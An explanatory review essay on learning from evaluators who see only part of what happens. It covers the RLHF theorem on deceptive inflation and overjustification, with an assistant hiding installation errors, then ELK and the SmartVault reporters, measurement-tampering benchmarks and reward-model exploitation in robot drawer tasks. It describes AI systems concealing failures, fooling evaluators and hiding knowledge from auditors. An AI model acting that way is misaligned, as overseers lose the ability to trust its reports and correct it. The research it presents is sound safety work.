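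The paper generalizes this threshold. If a visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one is worth r less, hiding benefits the assistant as long as the evaluator's suspicion of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). The threshold is five sixths when r is 1, as in the tables. It falls to one half when r is 5, because an evaluator who minds concealment more needs less suspicion to mark down an empty log.

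### Why standard RLHF learns the apparent return

The paper assumes that the evaluator compares attempts according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using apparent returns instead of true ones. Standard RLHF fits scores to these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in apparent return, so with unlimited comparisons the learned score equals G_obs plus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy scores best.

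The training program has thus fitted the data perfectly but learned the wrong thing. It next looks for the policy with the highest apparent average score, J_obs, rather than the highest true average, J. In the installation example, that policy hides errors. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because the comparisons still reflect only what people could see.

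Like *AI Deception*, the paper counts such behaviour as deceptive whether or not the system intends to mislead anyone.

In simulations with a success rate of one half, the researchers varied the penalty for hiding and the evaluator's suspicion, and trained a policy for each combination. The trained policies switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted. Because the simulated evaluator followed the assumed choice rule, this result checks the algebra but is not evidence about how people read logs.

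### The theorem

Let π* be a policy with the highest true average and π_obs a policy with the highest apparent average, and suppose that neither is also best by the other measure. The theorem states that, compared with π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The formal definitions are:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher than under π*, and so is the apparent average.
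- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower than under π*, and so is the true average.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the evaluator's belief about a given log stays the same while the policy changes. It also depends on the assumptions that led to G_obs, including unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who follows the choice formula exactly. It concerns the best policy for the learned score, which real training may not reach. The theory assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the computer, so it doesn't cover assistants that mislead the evaluator through written summaries of their work.

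The proof starts from the fact that, for any attempt, apparent return minus true return equals overestimation error minus underestimation error. Averaged over a policy's attempts, this becomes

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

By definition, π_obs looks at least as good as π* but is truly worse. Both sides must therefore be larger for π_obs than for π*, so π_obs must have a higher average overestimation error, a lower average underestimation error, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result using the difference J_obs − J, which it calls the evaluation error. An inferior policy can look best only if its evaluation error is large enough to make up for its lower true return. In the installation example, hiding errors lowers true return by 0.5 but raises the evaluation error by 2.7, so the policy looks better by 2.2.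 The whole 2.7 is overestimation, because half the attempts end in a hidden failure that the evaluator overrates by 5.4.

The theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how large or common they will be. It also doesn't make overestimation a reliable sign of a bad policy. In one of the paper's examples, evaluators overestimate the best policy. In another, they underestimate a poor policy, but training still chooses it because they could confuse the best action with a terrible one. An audit that finds no overestimation therefore doesn't show that training chose the right policy.

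### Paying to be seen

Overjustification is less intuitive, because giving the evaluator more information is usually good. The paper compares it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The adviser is better informed, but the research suffers because there is no time left to plan what comes next.

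In the paper's second software example, the assistant installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing. This time the default setting logs only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as no attempt. The assistant can add a "verbose" option that records success too, but it fills the log with output that the user would rather not see. Counting from the moment Python is in place, a successful installation is worth 5, or 4 with the verbose log, and a failed one is worth −1. With a success rate of one half, the averages depend as follows on how much the evaluator trusts that a silent log means success:

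| Policy | True average | Apparent, 10% trust | Apparent, 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

At 10% trust, the assistant uses verbose logging to prove that it did the work, at a real loss of 0.5. At 90% trust, it skips the work and gets credit for a silent success. It switches at 30%, where stopping and verbose logging look equally good. Default logging is actually the best policy, but it doesn't look best at any level of trust. Stopping always produces a silent log, while trying to install produces one only half the time and a visible error otherwise.

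The formal definition of overjustification is looser than this example suggests. The paper counts stopping at 90% trust as both overjustification and deceptive inflation, although the assistant reveals nothing. Under the best policy, the evaluator slightly underrates silent successes. An assistant that never installs NumPy has no successes to underrate, so its underestimation error is zero, and its true return is lower too. The term fits its ordinary meaning best when the policy gives something up to make its work visible.

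### Would evaluators learn to distrust silence?

People who keep receiving unusually quiet logs might become suspicious, and in the extreme case this would fully correct their evaluation. The paper proves that if the evaluator knows the policy exactly, understands the environment and reasons perfectly from the evidence, the apparent average equals the true average. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always tries to install CUDA and always hides errors would value an empty log at −6 and the policy at 0, its true value. The researchers call these conditions unrealistic.

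Economists have studied a similar argument about sellers who know more than their customers. If customers assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, every seller except the worst does better by disclosing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this kind of reasoning in a laboratory game where senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback.

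RLHF raters often lack that feedback. They judge one log after another, and nobody tells them which empty logs hid failures. Ordinary users may find out, but usually after they have given their rating. *RLHS* (2025), which studies people's mistaken predictions of later consequences, notes that the theory covers only the user's utility during the interaction. Someone whose CUDA installation failed silently may discover it only when a program won't run, and by then the thumbs-up may already be in the training data.

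Developers could try to make raters more suspicious. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which raters' beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. Showing raters examples of hidden failures might therefore make them more suspicious, although the study examined beliefs about ability, not concealment.

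But suspicion also penalises an assistant whose log is empty because it did nothing. If the installation in the CUDA example succeeded only one time in ten, doing nothing, worth 0, would be the best policy, since trying and showing errors would average −3.9. An evaluator who is 95% sure that an empty log conceals a failure would rate doing nothing at −5.7, hiding errors at about −4.5 and showing them at −3.9. Training would then produce an assistant that attempts a nearly hopeless installation to prove that it isn't hiding a failed one, which is overjustification. Lower suspicion would bring back the hidden errors. No level of suspicion makes doing nothing look best, because doing nothing always leaves an empty log, whereas an assistant that tries and hides its errors will sometimes have a success to show.

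In some situations, no way of judging the observations would work, however well raters learned. One of the paper's abstract examples shows this, and a choice between two ways of installing software can illustrate it. A careless method always finishes but leaves the software insecure. A careful method makes it secure but occasionally stops with a visible error. Both methods produce the same log when they finish. If raters prefer a finished log to an error, the careless method scores higher because it never shows an error. If they prefer the error, training favours failing every time, so the careful method never wins, even if it is by far the best.

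Distrusting silence is therefore most useful when good behaviour can easily leave a visible trace. In the CUDA example, developers could provide that trace by recording errors in a file that the assistant's commands can't redirect. The paper's results are meant to encourage developers to give evaluators a full view of the environment. Where doing so for every attempt would take too many resources, the paper suggests combining judgments based on partial observations, which take fewer resources, with judgments based on full observations.

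### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Another remedy leaves the evaluator's view limited but changes how the training program interprets their judgments. If the program is given the belief B, it can treat a preference as a judgment about what the evaluator thought had happened, and infer the true return from that.

This works well when observations are merely unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, outcome X is worth −1 and outcome Y is worth 2, and a noisy signal identifies each correctly two thirds of the time. An evaluator who initially considers them equally likely gives the signal for X an apparent return of (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 2 = 0, and the signal for Y a return of 1. A program given these probabilities can solve two equations in two unknowns to recover −1 and 2, up to the usual constant.

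When different outcomes produce the same observation, there are fewer equations than unknowns. In the four-outcome CUDA illustration, the evaluator's judgments of empty logs establish only that 0.9 times the value of doing nothing plus 0.1 times the value of a hidden failure equals −0.6. The true values, 0 and −6, satisfy this equation, but so do −0.6 and −0.6. If the program used the second pair, it would penalize hidden failures only slightly and would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator.

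Extra structure can supply the missing equations. The paper assumes that a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, so what the program learns from one log can help explain another. This is enough in the NumPy example. Suppose that having Python is worth 1 and that the evaluator gives a 10% probability to a silent NumPy success. A log with only a success message for Python then has an apparent return of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5. The program can learn the value of Python separately by comparing two unambiguous logs in which NumPy failed, one with Python in place and one without it. It can then use that value to calculate that a silent success is worth (1.5 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 6.

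The general result is that correct modelling recovers the true return up to a constant and a remainder that the paper calls the ambiguity. The ambiguity consists of every return function G′ that meets two conditions:

1. For each possible observation, G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief.
2. G′ is a sum of rewards for individual states.

The set of such G′ is ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the matrix of beliefs and Γ is the operation that adds state rewards into returns. Adding a G′ from this set to the true return would not change any choice probability, so even unlimited data could not rule out the altered return. If the only G′ in the set is zero everywhere, the evaluator's choices determine the true return up to a constant.

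In the paper's CUDA example, the feedback doesn't fully determine the return function. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the error-hiding option, so the judgments fix only the average value of those two kinds of success. A return function that gives an enormous value to success with the option, and a correspondingly low value to success without it, fits the data as well as the true one and rewards hiding errors. The paper also constructs a case in which standard RLHF picks the right action, while a worse action scores higher under some of the return functions compatible with the feedback. A program that models the evaluator correctly therefore still needs a good way to choose among the compatible return functions, or to act cautiously across them.

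The researchers used a simulated evaluator in both software examples to compare standard RLHF with a version given the evaluator's beliefs. Each program learned from the exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of attempts, with a penalty of 1 for hiding errors or for verbose output. Each setting produced the same policy in all ten runs.

| Example and success rate | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | With the belief modelled | Best policy |
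|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs and shows errors | Stops after drivers | Stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | Stops after Python | Default logging | Default logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | Verbose logging | Default logging | Default logging |

Modelling the belief corrected three of the four failures. The theory predicts the two NumPy results, since that example has no ambiguity. Both CUDA settings have some ambiguity, and the researchers attribute the success in one of them to luck. The experiment shows that the correction can work when the program has the exact belief table for a tiny environment. It involved no human raters or language models.

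In practice, developers could only estimate the table. The paper proves that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed belief produce only small errors in the learned return, but the size of the effect depends on the example. If the program in the Python calculation assumed 12% trust instead of the true 10%, it would calculate a value of about 5.2 for a silent success instead of 6. If it assumed 20%, it would calculate 3.5.

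### Beliefs about features

A belief table for a real computer would need a probability for every possible history of the machine given every possible log, and no evaluator thinks that way. Leon Lang, a co-author of the 2024 paper, and Patrick Forré developed a more realistic version in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025). It represents a belief as a list of feature strengths, such as how useful and how secure a program seems. The evaluator's values give each feature a weight, and the feedback reflects the weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes are present.

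In one of their examples, the evaluator approves code without noticing that it contains a vulnerability. Standard RLHF would treat this as approval of everything in the code. A program with a model of the evaluator's beliefs would attribute the approval only to the features the evaluator believed the code had. If the evaluator notices and penalises vulnerabilities in other code, the program can learn their weight there and apply it to the one the evaluator missed. If the evaluator never recognises a vulnerability, the feedback contains no information about how bad one is. The ambiguity disappears when the feedback determines every combination of weights that affects the true return, a condition that Lang and Forré call completeness.

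They relax the requirement because nobody can write down a person's full set of features. A belief model "covers" the evaluator's actual one if it can express any values the evaluator might have, together with the feedback that would follow from them. It may use different features, and more of them. A richer model is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but the feedback then has to determine more weights, which makes completeness harder to achieve.

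Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models, adapted to mimic what a human evaluator would believe, but they have not tested this. Even if it worked, the program would need two descriptions of each attempt, one of what the evaluator believed and one of what happened. In the case of the missed vulnerability, a learned dislike of insecure code can affect the reward only after something detects that the code is insecure. The 2024 paper suggests letting evaluators question the AI system about facts they cannot see, which would require a reliable way to find out what the system knows.

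## A vault watched by cameras

An evaluator who can't see an important fact might ask the AI system about it, since the system may have worked it out. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system so that people could trust its answers. They worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies how to keep powerful AI systems under human control.

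In one thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Its sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs them. The system contains a predictor, a network that forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. People watch predicted footage and judge whether the result looks good. A reward model learns their judgments, and a search program looks for the sequence of actions that the reward model scores highest.

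People can follow a simple plan step by step, but they can judge a complicated one only by the footage. One plan might keep the diamond on its pedestal, another might swap it for a copy, and a third might change what the camera shows. If all three produce the same footage, they have the same apparent return, so the search won't favor the plan that keeps the diamond.

More cameras would help. Suppose the search covers a million plans that lose the diamond, and each camera independently exposes nine in ten of them. Three cameras leave 1,000 plans with perfect footage, and six leave one. But the search ranks plans by their footage, so the remaining plan still ties for the top score. The cameras may also not be independent, because a plan that alters one camera's picture may alter the others too. However many sensors there are, people judge only the combined readings, which could in principle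 be the same with the diamond gone. The delusion box is the extreme case, because it controls everything the agent observes.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu thought it sensible to install many independent sensors but unwise to rely on them, because they might fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also disliked the idea of people adding more and more sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system.

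### Asking the predictor

Their alternative uses information the system already has. If the camera will show a diamond only because a copy has replaced the real one, a predictor that forecasts the footage by working out what will happen must represent the swap somewhere in its computation. This knowledge is "latent" because it affects the forecast without appearing in it.

The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor. It reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the diamond would disappear. An honest reporter would keep plans that only look good from scoring well.

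The 2021 report covers only plain questions about concrete facts, where one answer is clearly wrong and the predictor clearly has the information needed to rule it out. It leaves aside borderline cases and questions about what the AI intends.

To train the reporter, people need situations in which they know the right answer. They could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter for answers that match their own. They would hope that a reporter trained on these easy questions also answers honestly when people can no longer tell what happened.

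### Two reporters with the same training reward

This hope may fail because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call them the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and picks the matching human description, such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator uses only the footage and the list of actions to infer what a person would conclude from them.

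Let y be the true answer to a question and h the answer a person would give after seeing the footage and the actions. The training reward is 1 when the reporter's answer matches h and 0 otherwise.

1. The label is h, because a person supplied it.
2. The human simulator answers h, so it always earns 1.
3. The direct translator answers y, provided that the predictor has understood the situation. It earns 1 whenever y = h.
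4. People label only situations they understand, so y = h throughout the training set, and both reporters earn 1 every time.

They differ only where y and h differ, as in the last two rows of this table. The question is whether the diamond is still in the vault.

| Situation | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, footage clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
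| Diamond stolen, theft visible | No | No | No |
| Diamond safe, person misreads the footage | No | Yes | No |
| Diamond stolen, footage unchanged | None in training | No | Yes |

Mistakes in the labels give the human simulator an advantage over the direct translator. If people get 20 of 1,000 labels wrong, the simulator still earns full reward, while the translator loses 2% because its correct answers don't match the wrong labels. If training produced the simulator, relying on its answers would mean approving exactly the plans that already fooled people.

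Training might favour the translator even though the two earn equal reward, because the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered this plausible but wanted an argument that it would happen.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the problem. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's beliefs. A model that has been fooled can therefore be honest but wrong. They proved that a sufficiently capable model with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, which is why rewarding correct answers looks promising.

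Their other results limit that promise. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that maximizes the training reward simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, a training method with no preference among equally capable models may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

The "impossibility" in the title means that no guarantee is possible. The theorems don't estimate how often training would produce a simulator, and they don't rule out methods that favour honest models based on something other than their answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes one of the hardest parts of the original problem.

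### Training strategies and their counterexamples

The 2021 report is structured as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world in which that strategy produces a dishonest reporter. The breaker's world can be unlikely, but it must be coherent.

One strategy is to collect labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who watch the footage, and then records what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the vault. The operator exploits one, while a viewer happens to check three others and sees nothing wrong. The viewer's belief is false but the label is correct, so a reporter that simulates this viewer loses reward.

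The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels every time, except where the predictor was fooled as well, and there the direct translator would also be wrong. The strategy makes the simulated human more thorough but doesn't train the reporter to stop simulating one, so the reporter fails if the AI later finds a plan that depends on physics no person understands.

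The builder can try to raise that standard by having AI assistants teach people whatever the predictor has learned. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science. It might take far more computing to build an AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does than to build one that predicts the fold. ARC wanted a solution that adds only a little to the computing needed for training, and under that limit people might never learn everything the predictor has.

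Other strategies keep the labels and penalise some feature of the unwanted reporter. A penalty on complexity should favour the translator, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If the model of human reasoning took a million numbers to specify and the dictionary took 100,000, the human simulator would receive a much larger penalty.

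But the size of the dictionary depends on the predictor. If a more advanced predictor reasons about atoms or fields instead of solid objects, expressing "the diamond is in the vault" in its terms may take two million numbers. The model of human reasoning still takes one million, so the same penalty would then select the simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu used the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching two such different descriptions of the world, and they saw it as a central part of the problem.

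A penalty on computing time has better prospects. The translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to redo a person's reasoning from the footage. The breaker replies that human reasoning about the training questions may be fairly quick, while a lookup in an enormous predictor could be slow. Sufficiently difficult training questions might still give the translator a lasting advantage, and the report recommends further work on this.

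Each strategy in the report fails on at least one counterexample. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists. ARC then invited proposals from the public in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which describes the problem as still unsolved in the worst case.

### An experimental version from 2023

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the vault scenario into an experiment on language models. They built four collections of texts, each describing a situation in which several measurements are meant to reveal one fact. In the trusted part of each collection, the measurements always match the fact. In the untrusted part, some examples are false positives, which look good on every measurement.

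The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements and then tried to extract the fact from it. They could use the measurements and knew which examples were trusted, but they reserved the true answers for the untrusted examples for testing. The main score was the chance that a detector ranks a random real success above a random false positive. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

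| Collection | Measurements | Fact to recover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that act on a simulated vault | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | Whether the diamond is there | Three methods scored 0.89, 0.91 and 0.93 |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from three checks | Whether the company has the money | Best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
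| Texts with rules for revising them | Three features of the revised text | Whether the original meets a condition | Best method was notably better than the simple ones |
| Short programs with tests | Test results | Whether the program is correct | No method clearly beat the simple ones |

The vault collection had 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 40% were real successes and 10% false positives. Failed tampering often leaves measurements that disagree, and the method that scored 0.93 relies on this. For example, the vault's printed description might mention a diamond while the hardness reading is too low. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to distinguish such cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to examples where all the measurements looked good. This works if successful tampering leaves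 the same internal signs as failed tampering.

The programs with tests show when that assumption fails. A function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. A slightly different faulty function might pass one test and fail another without any tampering. Disagreement between tests then indicates an ordinary bug, and the probe has nothing distinctive to learn from.

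For the vault, the researchers also chose a cut-off without using true answers. They aimed to let through 5% of false positives, and two of the methods let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The paper describes the vault results inconsistently, in one place as almost matching a probe trained on the true answers and in another as not close.

The largest model in these experiments had seven billion parameters, which was small even by 2023 standards. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so the results don't show how well a detector would work once a policy was trained against it.

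### What later work has extracted

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed using a detector to check whether the model predicts a diamond on camera for the usual reason, instead of trying to elicit the model's knowledge. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned someone like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned someone like "Bob". The detectors learned normal activity from easy Alice questions and then had to pick out the Bob cases among hard questions.

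The best average score was 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks many scores were close to chance. The researchers had found that detectors could succeed by recognising the names, so they added more names, which made the task harder. Even a good detector of this kind can only detect that something is unusual, and an honest success in unfamiliar circumstances may be unusual too.

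Other researchers have trained models to keep a secret and then tried to extract it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) introduced three families of such models. Several techniques, some using only the model's answers and others reading its internal activity, raised an auditor's success rate at extracting the secret. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapted the Concealed Information Test, a method from criminal investigation that compares a suspect's reactions to the true detail and to plausible alternatives. The AI version compares how a model responds internally to different possible answers. It can distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that never knew it, provided nobody has trained the model to evade the test.

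A secret that researchers plant in a model may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) therefore uses models whose developers restricted output on politically sensitive subjects. These restrictions were not created for the experiment, and researchers can check what the models reveal against public records.

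Another family of tools translates a model's internal activity into words, as the vault's reporter is supposed to do. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which such translators, themselves language models, audited models with a trained-in behaviour. When the behaviour involved Italian food, a translator without it detected it with an accuracy of about 0.65, compared with about 0.19 for a translator that shared it. For a behaviour involving submarines, the figures were about 0.7 and 0.03. The vault's reporter could fail in a similar way, because it shares most of its computation with the predictor it is supposed to report on.

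*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to change what the model learns to report. During training, the model receives feedback from evaluators of varying quality and is told how good each one is. In use, developers ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This should draw on what the model knows about better evaluation, but the ideal evaluator never appears in training, so the breaker could still propose a model that simulates the best evaluator it saw in training.

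As of late 2026, researchers can often recover facts that a model withholds from an auditor. To score the methods in these tests, someone other than the model had to know the answer. The vault problem also includes facts that no person can check, and success with known secrets is only indirect evidence about those facts.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

A practical developer could object that the breaker wins too easily, because the breaker only has to describe a network that might exist, with no evidence that training would ever produce it. Training on easy questions might naturally produce honest reporting, and a method that works on every network people actually build would be valuable even if it would fail on a stranger one. ARC itself acknowledges in its prize announcement that the bad cases "may or may not come up in practice".

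Roger and colleagues aim for a lower standard, which is that methods work on average for concrete outcomes that people could measure reliably if nothing interfered with the measurements. A power plant fits this standard well because the main question is whether it generates electricity. Research fits poorly if people can recognise a good idea only after it has led to a complete solution. The standard therefore covers many useful tasks but excludes some of the ones people would most want advanced AI to do.

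Christiano, Cotra and Xu reply that a method's average performance today may not predict how well it will work later. A method that depends on people catching mistakes could stop working soon after AI systems surpass them, with little warning and little time to find another. They add that researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and that experimenters can learn from a counterexample what to look for, even if it never occurs. These are good reasons to study the worst case alongside practical methods, but not to reject a detector that catches most false positives now.

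ARC's more recent position is closer to that division of labour. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, its new executive director estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In the comments, the director accepts that it is fairly likely existing methods could work in principle, but worries that developers will apply them badly. ARC now hopes to explain mechanistically why a network gives good answers in training, and to use the explanation to predict when it would stop, for instance because it answers truthfully only when it detects signs of training. The director calls this a backup plan and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

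## Robots trained on scores from video

Robotics researchers already train policies on an AI model's judgment of camera footage, because a physical robot rarely has a ground-truth reward. In a simulator, a program can read the position of every object, so checking whether a drawer is open takes a line of code. In the real world, that information is usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. According to Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) in *RoboReward*, the usual alternatives are labelling attempts by hand, which is laborious, or hand-written reward formulas, which need long tuning and break easily.

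### From frames and an instruction to a score

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together so it can answer questions about a picture. When it is used as a reward model, it receives the instruction and frames from a robot's attempt, and its answer is converted into a numerical reward.

Lee and colleagues trained one such model, RoboReward-8B, to mark each attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The model gives each of the five marks a probability, and a training program can use the average. If the model gives 10% to a mark of 3, 20% to 4 and 70% to 5, the average is 4.6, which becomes 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Robometer, a rival model with four billion parameters, estimates at each frame the probability that the task has succeeded. The estimate for the last frame can serve as the reward.

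Most recordings of robots show successes, so a reward model trained on them learns little about failure. Lee and colleagues therefore created examples of failure by cutting some successful videos short and pairing others with instructions the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. On 2,831 test episodes with human-checked marks, RoboReward-8B was off by 0.67 of a mark on average, the smallest error among 22 models.

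They then used three sources of reward to train a physical robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result.

| Source of reward | Moves a toy monkey onto a towel | Opens a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robotics | 10% | 45% |

In simulation, too, more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues concluded that a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes is a useful guide to how well it will work in training.

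### The wrong drawer

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues showed that a reward model can look accurate and raise a robot's success rate while training it to do the wrong thing. Their evaluation setup, CriticHack, trains policies on a reward model's scores and uses the simulator's records to check what the robot did. In the main experiment, a simulated arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer opening if the robot has pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

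The robot used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise in steps into a short sequence of arm movements, then observes the scene again and produces the next sequence. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. In 512 test attempts, the robot opened the middle drawer 17.2% of the time and the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time.

Five training runs used Robometer's score as the reward, and three used RoboReward-8B's. Another five used a ground-truth reward, which was how far the middle drawer was open at the end, as a share of 54 millimetres, read from the simulator. Each run had 5,040 attempts, and all used the same task, cabinet layout and training method. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

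| Reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer openings |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer's score, the robot opened the correct drawer in about 27% of attempts and the wrong one in 25%. Wrong-drawer openings rose in all five Robometer runs and in three repeat runs. The small rise in these openings under the ground-truth reward is within the margin of error. That reward did not penalize touching the upper drawer, but giving no credit for opening it was enough to prevent the problem.

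Luo and colleagues also trained a second starting policy, already partly trained on learned rewards, and compared its attempts in the same test scenes before and after. Across five runs, among attempts that had first failed without opening the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer openings, while 50 wrong-drawer openings became successes. Training had therefore replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that pulled a drawer, rather than moving the robot from the right drawer to the wrong one, and the reward did little to favour the right drawer.

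The robot also made the mistake outside the simulator. Luo and colleagues ran the policies, with no further training, on a physical arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. They ran 120 trials of the starting policy and, for each reward, 40 trials of each of the three policies trained with it.

| Policy on the physical robot | Successes | Wrong-drawer openings |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
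| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the ground-truth reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Before the first trial, the researchers chose to compare wrong-drawer openings under the two rewards. The gap was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The physical trials are less conclusive about whether Robometer training improved success, because the interval for that change includes zero.

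Robometer's developers recommend a different setup, which penalizes the robot for every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. This raised successes by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer openings by 11.1. In a related experiment, 89% of wrong-drawer openings triggered the stopping rule, but only 73% of successes did. The rule also stopped wrong-drawer attempts about 60 steps earlier on average, so they received a smaller total penalty for time.

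### Why the usual checks found nothing

Developers commonly check whether a reward model separates successes from failures, and whether the policy's success rate rises in training. Robometer passed both checks.

How well scores separate successes from failures is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Like the score for the vault detectors, it is the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. When the only failures included were those where the robot opened the wrong drawer, it was 0.539, barely better than chance.

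The overall figure hides the weak one because wrong-drawer openings were only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%. The other 352 were mostly attempts that made little progress, and these were easy to tell from successes, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

Robometer's overall AUROC would have been about 0.76 even if it had ranked every wrong-drawer opening above every success. Its rankings were close to this for the second starting policy and the policies trained from it. Wrong-drawer openings usually outscored successes and made up 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, yet the overall AUROC across almost 21,000 attempts was 0.813.

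AUROC is also the wrong comparison for this purpose, because weak optimisation favours any outcome that scores above the average of the attempts it is compared with. The starting policy's attempts averaged 0.32 overall, while its successes averaged 0.64 and its wrong-drawer openings 0.61. Training therefore made both outcomes more common, even though successes scored slightly higher.

Lee and colleagues' findings are compatible with this. They measured how often the policy succeeded, and success rose in the drawer experiments too. But we can learn little about the remaining failures from a rising success rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward can improve a policy without faithfully measuring progress.

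To find the cause, Luo and colleagues had Robometer score 3,584 recorded attempts again, changing only the instruction.

| Instruction | Average score when the robot opened the middle drawer | Average score when it opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

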